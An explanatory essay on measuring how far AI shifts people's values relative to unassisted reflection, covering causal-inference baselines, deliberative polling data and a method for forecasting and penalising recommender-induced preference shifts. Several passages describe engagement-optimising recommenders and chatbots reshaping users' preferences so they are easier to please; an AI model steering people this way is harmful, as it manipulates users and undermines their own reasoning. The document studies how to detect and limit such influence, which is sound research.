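# Measuring how far AI shifts people's values, compared with reflection without AI

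## Value steering and why measuring it needs a comparison

Value steering is the causal influence of an artificial intelligence (AI) system on where a person's values end up. A chatbot can steer values while helping someone think through a career change, and a recommender system, the software that selects what appears in a video or news feed, can do so over months of viewing. The definition includes influence that is unintended or beneficial.

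People often change their minds without AI, just as patients often recover without treatment. Comparing a person's values before and after they use a chatbot therefore doesn't separate the chatbot's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Measuring steering requires an estimate of what the person's values would have been without the chatbot.

### An AI that acts on what people would want

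The question has roots in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposed that a future superintelligent AI should be built to act on what people would want after they had thought better. In its simplest case, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A honours his decision but leaves him without a diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along.

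Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea to all of humanity. The AI should work out what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together, and act where those wishes agree. The clause about growing up together matters for measurement. Yudkowsky did not want the AI to extrapolate a person who decides everything alone in a padded cell, because people normally form their views in company.

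He pictured the AI building a detailed model of each mind. It should then approximate what would happen if someone gave you new knowledge, had you sit and think for a year, or watched how your opinions changed over fifty more years of growing up. He recognized that this process may have no single endpoint, and he called this "spread". Suppose we ask Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, how an AI should work. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible Freds would reach different answers. The essay *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates how far a person could change by contrasting a forager who wants to be the next chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game on a grid turns out.

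Spread means Fred's education could have several outcomes, so whoever chooses the lessons and their order can decide which one he reaches, and can then truthfully report that the educated Fred wants it. Yudkowsky noticed a related problem in his own design, CEV. Its output would be one of the major forces shaping the future that the AI was trying to extrapolate, and he was still looking for a way to keep the calculation from becoming circular. He also thought the AI should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning. He believed this would hurt them, because people should invent their own philosophies.

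Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, give the example of someone who is offered a better-paid job in another city but whose partner prefers to stay where they live now. The person asks a chatbot what to consider. The chatbot presents both sides and recommends nothing, but it may discuss the career at length and the relationship only briefly. Suppose it then asks which matters more, and the person answers "my career". The answer is sincere, and a faithful assistant would act on it, but the chatbot may have produced it. Asking the person again, more carefully, would not reveal this influence, because by then the career really does matter more to them.

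### Values, attitudes, judgments and preferences

What exactly has moved in that example? It could be any of several things, and researchers measure them differently.

A value is a general standard of what matters to a person, applied across situations. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist behind a widely used theory of values, separates values from attitudes because attitudes usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives obedience and honesty as examples of values because they may be relevant at work or school, in sport or politics, with family or strangers. An attitude is a view on one issue, such as whether employers should pay for relocation. A judgment is a verdict on one case, such as "this person should take this job."

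People's judgments can change without their values changing. When Fred learns where the diamond is, he switches boxes, but he still wants diamonds as much as before. The job-seeker who learns that the new post involves weekly travel may turn it down without caring any less about success. So an experiment that records only judgments cannot establish that anyone's values changed.

"Preference" has the least settled meaning of the four words. In recommender research it means the weights that determine which items a person chooses or enjoys at a given time. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use it far more broadly, for any mental process that brings about a liking or disliking. They distinguish between asking people what they prefer (stated preferences) and watching what they choose (revealed preferences). People may answer dishonestly,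 and the wording of a question can sway them. Choices can be ambiguous, since someone who watches three hours of short videos may want to do exactly that, or may want to stop and fail. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone both what a person prefers and how rationally the person pursues it without adding normative assumptions. Commercial recommender systems still rely on behaviour, because it predicts future behaviour better than ratings do.

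Researchers usually measure attitudes and judgments with a rating scale, for instance from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Measuring values requires questions that don't tie the answer to one issue. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes questionnaires that present short portraits of people, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and ask respondents how similar each person is to them. The idea is that people can recognise their own values in a comparison even if they have never put them into words. The newest version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 portraits covering 19 values. Schwartz arranges these values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite, so concern for one's own success is opposite concern for the welfare of others.

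A person who rates every portrait 5 and a person who rates every portrait 3 express the same priorities, because neither rates any value above another. Rahman and colleagues therefore follow Schwartz's advice and subtract each person's average rating from that person's scores, which leaves the importance of each value relative to the rest. As a result, when one score rises, others must fall. In their experiment, the relative score for concern for others fell although the raw ratings hardly moved, because participants had rated the portraits higher overall. The drop therefore doesn't show that participants became less concerned about other people.

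Schwartz notes that people's priorities in a particular situation may vary around their general ones. A questionnaire given five minutes after a conversation may measure priorities that the conversation brought to mind, which can fade. To show that people's general priorities have changed, researchers have to ask again later, ideally about something else.

### Two outcomes, of which one is visible

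Take a person and a value score, and write Y(1) for the score the person would have after using the AI and Y(0) for the score the same person would have under the baseline, the condition that serves as the point of comparison. The induced shift for that person is

Y(1) − Y(0).

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out this definition of an effect, building on the work of the statistician Donald Rubin. Both quantities, which statisticians call potential outcomes, belong to the same person over the same period. This makes the definition exact but hard to apply, because the person either used the AI or did not, so one of the two outcomes can never be observed. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

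We can learn what a light switch does by turning it off and on and checking the lamp each time. This works because a lamp plausibly meets Holland's two conditions: it responds the same way at any hour, and having been off doesn't affect how it responds later. Neither condition holds for a person reflecting on what matters in life. A week of thinking alone changes the person who then uses the chatbot, and the reverse order is worse. Even the questionnaire may change people, since earlier research that Rahman and colleagues cite found that asking people about their values can shift those values. Laboratory scientists can also compare identical specimens, but no two people are identical.

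We can't measure the effect on each individual, but we can estimate the average effect. The mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), so we can estimate the two means from different people. If a coin toss decides who uses the AI, assignment doesn't depend on anyone's character, mood or the direction in which their values were already changing. The average outcome among people without the AI therefore estimates what the average would have been among the people with it, had they not used it.

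The coin toss is essential because people who choose to use a chatbot may already be changing differently from those who don't. Suppose that people who seek out a chatbot to discuss their careers were already growing more ambitious, and would have reached 4.7 on some scale of ambition without it, while everyone else would have reached 4.5. If the chatbot adds 0.3 for everyone who uses it, users will reach 5.0 and non-users 4.5. The gap is 0.5, but 0.2 of that would exist without the chatbot.

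Holland adds two cautions. The first is that an effect is always relative to some other condition, so a chatbot's effect on values is undefined until someone names the baseline. Rahman and colleagues compared people who talked with a chatbot against people who read a fixed AI-written text. Their result is the effect of conversation beyond reading, which could differ from the effect of AI compared with no AI at all. Which baseline, if any, represents a person's un-steered path is disputed. The second caution concerns the average. If a chatbot moves half its users up by 1.3 points and the other half down by 0.7, the average effect is 0.3, although no user moved by that amount. An average of zero can also result from large shifts in opposite directions, as one would expect from an assistant that pushes each user further the way they already lean. Researchers can look for such patterns by estimating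 the average separately in subgroups, but this still doesn't give the effect on any one person.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter asks people to rate the importance of personal success on a seven-point scale. A randomly chosen half then reflect with a chatbot, while the other half reflect for the same amount of time without one. Afterward, everyone rates the importance of personal success again.

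| Group | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 4.0 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| Without AI | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Difference | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The raw change in the assisted group is 0.8. Most of it would have happened anyway, because people who thought about the question alone moved by 0.5. The average induced shift is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The difference between the end scores is also 0.3 here, because the two groups start level. Groups in real samples rarely start exactly level, and subtracting each group's starting score removes that chance difference. Rahman and colleagues compute their main result this way.

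A before-and-after comparison can also understate the chatbot's effect. If the assisted group had stayed at 4.0, the comparison would have shown no change. But the induced shift would have been −0.5, because the chatbot would have prevented the change that reflection would have produced.

Whether 0.3 can be distinguished from chance depends on the number of people and how much their scores vary. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 (a measure of their typical distance from the average) and each group has 50 members, the difference between the groups' average end scores has a standard error of about 0.2. The true shift could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7. With 200 people in each group, the standard error halves, and a true shift of zero starts to look unlikely.

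Studies use different scales, so researchers usually convert a shift into an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between means divided by a standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the shift of 0.3 gives d = 0.3. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. If people's starting scores vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the same 0.3 points give d = 0.5. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the largest shift was 0.429 scale points and the standard deviation at the start was 0.837, so d = 0.51.

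Papers divide by different standard deviations when they calculate d. Some use the spread of scores before the experiment, and others use the spread of individual changes, which is often smaller because people who start high tend to stay high. In the worked example, suppose the standard deviation is 1.0 at both times and the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.8. The changes then have a standard deviation of about 0.63, and dividing by that raises d from 0.30 to 0.47, even though no one's values moved any further. A noisy questionnaire widens the spread, which shrinks d. Comparing effect sizes from two papers therefore requires checking which standard deviation each one used.

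### A shift may be learning

This arithmetic doesn't show that the chatbot did anything wrong. The table would look the same whether the 0.3 came from flattery or from a good argument for taking one's own ambitions seriously, which people would thank the chatbot for.

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. They argue that how a preference changes matters as well as what it becomes, since people have preferences about how their preferences form. On the account they draw on, subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want, while learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable. They also cite the view that influence becomes manipulative when it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. To apply any of these tests, a researcher has to examine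 what the AI said and how the person took it in, not just the end scores.

When people are asked afterwards whether they approve of a change in their values, they answer with the changed values, so their approval may itself be partly a result of the AI's influence. Franklin and colleagues give this kind of approval real weight, using the term "meta-preferences" (preferences about which preferences to have). It would be more informative to ask people beforehand which kinds of change they would welcome, or to compare approval between the two groups as well.

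The unassisted group's conclusions aren't necessarily correct either, because people who think alone can rationalise. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. An AI that led Fred to see this would shift him far from where he was heading, and hardly anyone would want it to hold back.

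## How people's values move when they reflect without AI

To measure how much a chatbot changed someone's values, an experimenter needs to know how much they would have changed through reflection alone. Some of the most detailed measurements come from political science, where researchers bring random samples of citizens together to discuss policy and survey them before and after. These surveys record attitudes to policies, not values, but they show how much people's views can change when they deliberate without AI.

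### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the event, America in One Room, as a Deliberative Poll. Such a poll is meant to show what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly, and others to discuss it with.

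NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants from its nationally representative panel. Before seeing any materials, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). They then received briefings with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views had checked these briefings. The organisers randomly assigned people to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend and alternated between their own discussions and sessions with panels of experts. Moderators, who were trained not to reveal their own opinions, took the groups through the arguments in the briefings and asked for further ones. Participants didn't have to vote or reach agreement. Just before leaving, they rated the proposals again confidentially.

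Some changes were very large. Republicans' average support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 7.05 to 4.72, while Democrats, who already opposed the idea, went from 3.30 to 2.39. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to return fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats moved most on the economy. The share of them who favored a government-funded bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%. The parties started out sharply opposed on 26 proposals, and their averages ended up closer together on 22 of them.

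Democrats in Dallas worried about how much some of the economic proposals would add to the national debt. That worry could lead someone to stop supporting the newborn bond without caring any less about poor children.

### What the control group did

A control group of 844 people from the same panel answered essentially the same questions over about the same period, but received no briefings and took part in no organised discussion. Their answers hardly changed. For example, Democrats rated how warmly they felt toward Republicans on a "feeling thermometer", where higher is warmer. The average rose from 19.49 to 32.56 among participants, a gain of 13.07, and fell by 0.69 in the control group. The estimated effect of the weekend is therefore 13.07 + 0.69 = 13.76 degrees. News events, the passing of time and answering a questionnaire twice can't easily explain this difference, because they applied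 to the control group too.

The control group shows what happens when people carry on as usual, which is a different baseline from unassisted reflection, because nobody asked them to spend a weekend thinking about immigration. Suppose a third group of voters had spent the same weekend with a chatbot, and its Republicans had ended at 4.7 on refugees. A comparison with the control group would suggest that the chatbot had moved them by more than two points, while a comparison with the people in Dallas would show no effect.

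The two groups also differed before the weekend began. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report that the share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points higher in the control group, and that the control group's policy views were 0.33 points more conservative on a ten-point scale. People who will give up a weekend for politics may also be readier to change their minds, and subtracting the starting scores wouldn't correct for that. Fishkin and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. At the start, both groups gave nearly the same answers about whether people who strongly disagree with them have good reasons, and they did about equally well on five of seven general political knowledge questions. These similarities are reassuring, but a survey may not detect how persuadable someone is.

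### Free of AI but not of influence

People other than the participants chose the 47 proposals, wrote the briefings and invited the experts. The organisers took balance seriously, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Opinion on immigration still moved mostly one way. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, whose situations became part of the discussion. Stanford News (2021) reports that attitudes shifted as people learned how a policy would affect others personally, and Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, credited the empathy that grew as participants got to know one another. A group with different personal experiences might have reached different views.

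The discussion seems to matter more than the reading. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier Deliberative Polls in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. A control group that read the briefings at home would probably have looked much more like the people who carried on as usual than like the people in Dallas.

Discussion can also drive people apart. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that like-minded people who talk among themselves mostly hear arguments for their own side, compare themselves with one another and become more extreme. The Dallas organisers designed the weekend to prevent this. So the conclusions these voters would have reached through discussion without AI depend on who takes part and whether anyone brings up the other side. A weekend may be enough to produce some of what Yudkowsky called "spread".

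### Ten months later

The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020. To summarise the results, they averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). These are the participants' averages:

| Issue | Before | End of weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
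| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants moved left on four issues and right on the economy, so the overall score fell by only 0.27 even though views on immigration and foreign policy each moved by a point or more. By July most of these shifts had disappeared, but the small shift on health care remained. After allowing for changes in the control group, Fishkin and colleagues conclude that the effects on policy views appear not to last.

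The July answers were not necessarily participants' real views, because participants had gone home to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign, and those influence people too. Fishkin and colleagues treat the views at the end of the weekend as the public's considered judgment and regard some reversion as normal, because memories fade. Researchers running an experiment on AI must also choose whether to treat immediate or later answers as people's considered views, and if they measure only once, they have already chosen.

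In October 2020, 59.5% of participants in the deliberation weekend said they would vote for Joe Biden, compared with 44.6% of the control group. The participants were already somewhat more liberal before the weekend, so the raw gap overstates the effect of deliberating. Fishkin and colleagues estimate that the weekend's changes in policy views raised the probability of a Biden vote by about two percentage points overall, and by about six among people with moderate views. Most of the gap must therefore have other causes. They argue that deliberation also made people more politically engaged, which they call a "civic awakening".

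### Asking the same people twice

A weekend in Dallas is a strong intervention. Individual answers move even when nobody intervenes at all.

Psychologists often study moral judgment with sacrificial dilemmas, in which saving several people requires causing the death of one. In one online experiment, 288 people judged six of these dilemmas on a seven-point scale and judged them again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed. For a typical dilemma, about half of them gave a different rating the second time, and those who changed moved by almost two points. About one in seven crossed the midpoint, switching between thinking that the person should act and thinking that the person should not. The correlation between first and second ratings averaged 0.66.

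When asked a third time, people who had changed their rating once were more likely to change it again, which one wouldn't expect if they had thought it over and settled on a good reason. Only 16% said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas, and they accounted for about a sixth of the changed ratings. The other changes may come from inattention, mood, or a real lack of settled opinion. This instability isn't limited to sacrificial dilemmas such as the runaway trolley. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* compared such dilemmas with two questionnaires about general moral principles and found that all three were similarly stable.

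This instability has a direct cost. If scores have the same standard deviation σ on both occasions and a correlation of r, the standard deviation of individual changes is

σ√(2(1 − r)).

With r = 0.66, that comes to 0.82σ. Suppose an AI shifts people by 0.3σ on average, as in the earlier worked example. A typical person's week-to-week change is more than twice as large, so we can learn almost nothing about the AI's effect by comparing one user's values before and after. An experiment would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. If the correlation were 0.8, about 70 per group would be enough.

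Random changes like these largely cancel out in a group average, so the Dallas control group's average could stay the same while many of its members' scores changed. They don't cancel out if researchers select people by their starting scores. Republicans who began at 10 on admitting fewer refugees averaged 6.49 after the weekend, but a score of 10 can only stay the same or fall, and some would have fallen anyway. A control group is therefore essential for judging how much of the drop was due to the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues compared people who started at the extremes with the control group, and the parties still converged significantly on all 26 proposals.

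### A few minutes of reflection

A short period of private reflection might shift people's values less than a weekend of discussion but more than an idle week, when values only fluctuate slightly. Private reflection is the closest comparison to a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot, but the evidence on it is poor.

In one of the best-known experiments, by Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), participants read about consensual incest between adult siblings, followed by either a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. The strength of the argument mattered more when participants had time to reflect, as we would expect if they were reasoning. Sykora, in *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*, gives the sample as 142 people from a Harvard study pool. If they were split evenly across the four combinations of argument strength and reflection time, each group had about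 35 people, which is few for answers this unstable.

*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two larger, preregistered replications with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to reflect. Among the first 347 students, neither the argument nor the time to reflect had a detectable effect. Among the next 717, a strong argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for those who had time to reflect. Paxton and colleagues had also found that people who first solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers became more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. FORRT's replication atlas has an entry, also titled *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, that lists two further failed replications of their work, one of which tested the puzzles.

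Two minutes or a few puzzles may not be enough to make people reflect, so these failures don't prove that reflection has no effect. How people use the time may matter more. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. A control group told to "think it over" could therefore produce a different baseline from one told to "write down your reasons."

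Even the format of a question can change which of two actions people judge more moral, as Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in *Moral preference reversals*, which reports six studies with 719 people in total. An experiment that uses one format before the conversation and another afterwards could record a shift caused entirely by the change in format.

### When the question changes the answer

People's general values should be steadier than their judgments about single cases. Rahman and colleagues report that earlier research found a person's overall ranking of values changes slowly, over years. People left alone for an afternoon should therefore show almost no average change in their general values.

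Researchers have deliberately changed people's reported values without AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 such experiments, which had small to medium effects (by convention, a d of roughly 0.2 to 0.5). After one 30-minute intervention, the effect was still detectable four weeks later. Some experimenters primed particular values, and others made people dissatisfied with themselves or reminded them of death. Because these methods targeted particular values, the results show how much values can be changed, but not how they change when no one is trying to influence them.

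Asking people to analyse their reasons for holding a value can also change how important they say the value is. Perhaps people have never had to defend many of their values, and when they examine them, they find they have more or fewer reasons than they thought.

This finding creates a problem for experiments on AI, because a chatbot that helps someone reflect will naturally ask why something matters to them. If the control group spends those ten minutes reading, the measured effect of the AI will include the effect of explaining oneself. A control group that answered the same questions on paper would separate the two effects.

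The questionnaire at the start raises a similar difficulty. Both groups fill it in, so any effect it has equally on everyone cancels out when the groups are compared. But people in the AI group who have just rated 57 portraits of other people's values may bring up those values with the chatbot, while the control group has no such conversation. Researchers can test for this by giving the first questionnaire to a random half of each group and the final one to everybody. If the gap between the AI and control groups is larger among people who answered the first questionnaire, part of the AI's apparent effect depends on their having answered it.

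## Estimating preference shifts before a recommender is deployed

An experiment with a control group measures a shift after it has happened. A company about to change its video feed would rather know beforehand how the new feed will change its users' preferences, but it can't try every candidate on real people for a year. It does have records of what its earlier feeds showed people and what they picked. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes using such records to forecast how preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet, and comparing the forecast with a baseline.

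Their main worry is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. If the reward is engagement over many months, the system can increase it by changing people so that they are easier to please, even if nobody intends this. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and someone with a strong taste for one thing may bring in more engagement than someone with mild tastes for several. A myopic recommender maximises only the immediate response, but it still affects what people come to like.

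These are preferences in the narrow sense used in recommender research, so a viewer who has come to enjoy short clips because of their feed may still care about the same things in life as before. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their measure isn't well suited to capturing long-term preferences, let alone values.

### A hidden vector and a rule for choosing

At each step *t* the recommender shows the user a slate, *s*ₜ, which is a list of items, and the user picks one of them, *x*ₜ. The rule that produces the next slate from all the earlier slates and choices is the recommender's policy, π. Each item is a vector, a list of numbers describing its features, and the user's preferences at that step are another vector of the same length, *u*ₜ. The value the user gets from the item is the dot product of the two:

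r̂ₜ(uₜ) = uₜ · xₜ.

Suppose there are only two features, and a documentary is represented as (1, 0) and a short clip as (0, 1). A viewer with preferences (0.8, 0.6) gets 0.8 from the documentary and 0.6 from the clip.

The platform sees the slates and the choices but never sees *u*ₜ. To work backwards from choices to preferences, it needs a choice model, an assumption about how people pick. Carroll and colleagues use a standard one from economics, in which the probability of picking item *x* is proportional to

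(share of x in the slate) × exp(β u · x).

The number β controls how reliably people pick what they like best. If documentaries and clips each fill half the slate and β is 1, our viewer picks a documentary about 55% of the time. If β is 4, that rises to 69%. But if clips fill three quarters of the slate and β is 1, the viewer picks a documentary only 29% of the time, despite preferring documentaries. Someone who only counted clicks would mistake the recommender's selection for the viewer's taste, and the choice model corrects for this.

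The choice model has to come from outside the data because behaviour alone doesn't determine it, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests. For example, someone who picks documentaries 73% of the time from an evenly split slate might like documentaries much better than clips (a gap of 1 between the two scores) and choose rather randomly (β = 1), or like them slightly better (a gap of 0.25) and choose more consistently (β = 4). Both cases produce the same click rate, but the implied strength of preference differs by a factor of four.

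Carroll and colleagues considered estimating the choice model and the changes in preferences together. But a known algorithm for this requires specifying how many dimensions the user's internal state has and assuming that the state changes linearly, and they didn't want to do either. They point out, fairly, that earlier simulations had assumed everything about how preferences change, whereas theirs assumes only how people choose.

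### Learning how preferences move

The next step is to train a neural network on the records. The network takes a user's slates and choices up to step *t* and produces a probability distribution over the user's preferences at step *t* + 1. Nobody can check that distribution directly. So the choice model combines it with the next slate to give a probability for each item the user might pick:

P(xₜ₊₁ | history, sₜ₊₁) = Σᵤ P(xₜ₊₁ | u, sₜ₊₁) · P(u | history).

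The network's predictions of users' choices can be checked against records of what they picked. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probabilities to the items people chose. The network estimates preferences as an intermediate step in predicting choices, and these estimates are right only if the choice model is right and no other set of preferences would explain the same choices equally well.

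To forecast the effect of a new policy, π′, before it is deployed, the researchers start from a user's real history. The network estimates the user's next preferences, π′ supplies a slate, and the computer draws a choice at random using the predicted probabilities. It then adds the slate and the choice to the history as if they had happened, and repeats the process. Many runs give a range of preferences the user might end up with, and averaging across users gives a forecast for the whole population.

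Each round extends the simulated user's history under π′, but the network was trained only on histories produced by older policies. Carroll and colleagues hope that real platforms have tried enough different policies for their records to include histories like those π′ would produce.

### Scoring a shift

A forecast that preferences will move doesn't establish that anything is wrong. Rather than define bad shifts, Carroll and colleagues name a few paths that they are willing to trust, which they call "safe shifts", and flag whatever departs from them for a closer look. They measure the departure like this:

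D(u^π, u^safe) = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ^π − xₜ · uₜ^safe].

Here *x*ₜ is the item the user picks under policy π, and E is the average over possible runs. The item has two scores, one based on the user's preferences under π and the other on the preferences the same user would have had on the safe path. D is the difference between the two scores, added up over time.

Suppose our viewer's preferences would have been (0.8, 0.6) on the safe path, but a feed full of clips has moved them to (0, 1). The viewer now picks a clip, whose features are also (0, 1). The clip's value is 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 under the new preferences and 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 under the safe ones. This step therefore adds 0.4 to D, and ten such steps would add 4.

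D measures how far people have come to pick things that they wouldn't have enjoyed on the safe path. That is worth knowing, but D isn't quite a distance, because two people whose preferences have moved equally far can get different scores. Suppose the viewer instead picks an item whose direction lies exactly halfway between the two sets of preferences, roughly (0.45, 0.89). It scores 0.89 under both sets, so D is zero even though the viewer's preferences have turned by 53 degrees. If the viewer picks an item closer to the old preferences, such as (0.6, 0.8), D is −0.16. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace D.

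They use two baselines. One, which they call "very crude", is the user's initial preferences, held fixed. It has the same fault as any before-and-after comparison.

Carroll and colleagues call the other baseline natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes a person would go through if they had access to all content, could take it all in, and fully controlled how their own preferences developed. No one is in that position, so the researchers substitute a recommender that shows random items, which at least removes the recommender's power to select what people see.

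The same measure can also serve in training. One takes the user's engagement and subtracts D for each baseline, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Since D itself contains the engagement score, the terms combine into

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) r̂(current) + ν₁ r̂(initial) + ν₂ r̂(random feed),

where all three terms score the same picks, each by a different version of the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues gave the three versions equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. A recommender trained this way has to please the person the user is now, the person they were at the start, and the person a random feed would have made them. (Their pseudocode adds D where their derivation subtracts it. Anyone who copied it literally would reward the shifts.)

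### A test on invented users

Nobody knows the true preferences of real people, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences the researchers had defined. The simulation represents preferences and items as directions on a circle. An item scores 1 if it points the same way as the user's preferences and −1 if it points the opposite way. The users' preferences start at around 130 degrees.

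The users' preferences change according to a model adapted from economics. In this model, people drift towards whatever is convenient to like, but also give weight to what they already like. They expect tomorrow's feed to resemble the most common items in today's, so a recommender that keeps showing content from one part of the circle makes it convenient to come to like that content.

Carroll and colleagues added two attractors, at 80 and 270 degrees, where users choose more predictably and so yield more engagement. The pull at 270 degrees is much stronger (β is 4 there, against 1 at 80 degrees). Under a random feed, users' preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards 80 degrees. The reinforcement-learning policy instead bunched them tightly around 270 degrees, and the myopic policy had a weaker version of the same effect. The researchers ask how we would feel about this if the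 circle were a political spectrum.

For the first comparison, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers scored them with full knowledge of how those users work. The figures are totals per run, averaged over 1,000 runs:

| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
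| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning beat the myopic policy on engagement, the usual standard, by 7.49 to 5.71. But users would have got almost nothing from the items they chose under unpenalised reinforcement learning if judged by their initial preferences (−0.08), and would have disliked them if judged by the preferences a random feed would have given them (−1.09). Scores can be negative because an item's value depends on the angle between it and the user's preferences, so an item at 270 degrees is worth 1 to a user whose preferences have moved there and about −0.77 to one whose preferences are still at 130 degrees. D is the difference between the columns, and relative to the random-feed path it is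 8.58 for unpenalised reinforcement learning, 3.70 for the unpenalised myopic policy and 0.71 for penalised reinforcement learning.

The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalised policy was trained to increase that sum, so the rise shows only that the training worked. The simulation can't show whether users were better off, because that depends on whether the sum is a good measure of what is good for them.

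The drop in engagement is more informative. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which left the penalised policy below even the plain myopic one. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight, but a company that depends on engagement would notice it. Oddly, the penalty raised the myopic policy's engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. A policy that looks only one step ahead can't plan for either goal, and Carroll and colleagues call its behaviour under the penalty somewhat arbitrary.

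### When the estimates replace the truth

A real platform would have to do all this with the learned network. To test the network, the researchers generated 10,000 ten-step trajectories, trained it on 7,500 of them and tested it on the rest. It predicted users' next preferences nearly as well as a calculation that used the exact rules for how preferences change. It also worked well with a somewhat wrong choice model, but a less accurate one made the results worse. A platform could detect a wrong choice model in its own records, because such a model predicted choices less well.

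They then trained policies against the network instead of the simulated users, and compared the network's scores with the true ones:

| Policy (reinforcement learning) | True sum | Estimated sum | True random-feed score | Estimated random-feed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Trained on the users, with penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
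| Trained on the network, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| Trained on the network, with penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The network correctly ranked both penalised policies well above both unpenalised ones. Carroll and colleagues say the estimates preserve the ordering of the policies, which is true between these two groups, but the estimates reverse the order of the two penalised policies by a small margin.

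The absolute figures are more worrying. For the unpenalised policy trained on the network, the estimated sum is more than double the true one, 7.17 against 3.36. The random-feed score has the wrong sign. From the estimate of 1.48, a designer would conclude that the users' random-feed selves would have been mildly pleased with what the users were picking, when they would have disliked it. The estimated D relative to the random-feed path is 5.01 and the true value is 8.23, so the network underestimated the shift by about 40%. The estimates for the penalised policies were close. The method was therefore least accurate for the recommenders that shifted people most, and its errors made them look safer than they were.

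The estimates were probably too favourable because the network had seen too little sustained pressure in one direction. Half of its training data came from a recommender that picked the theme of each slate at random, and the other half from one that showed a random feed 80% of the time, so neither would often have pushed a user the same way ten times in a row. A policy trained against the network may also have learned to exploit its mistakes, but this can't fully explain the errors, because the estimates were also far too favourable for the unpenalised policy trained on the users themselves (a D of 3.53 against a true 8.58).

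That mixture also made the baseline easy to estimate. The network's forecast of natural shifts closely matched what 1,000 simulated users did under a random feed, but the network had learned from many nearly random feeds, and commercial platforms rarely show people random items for long.

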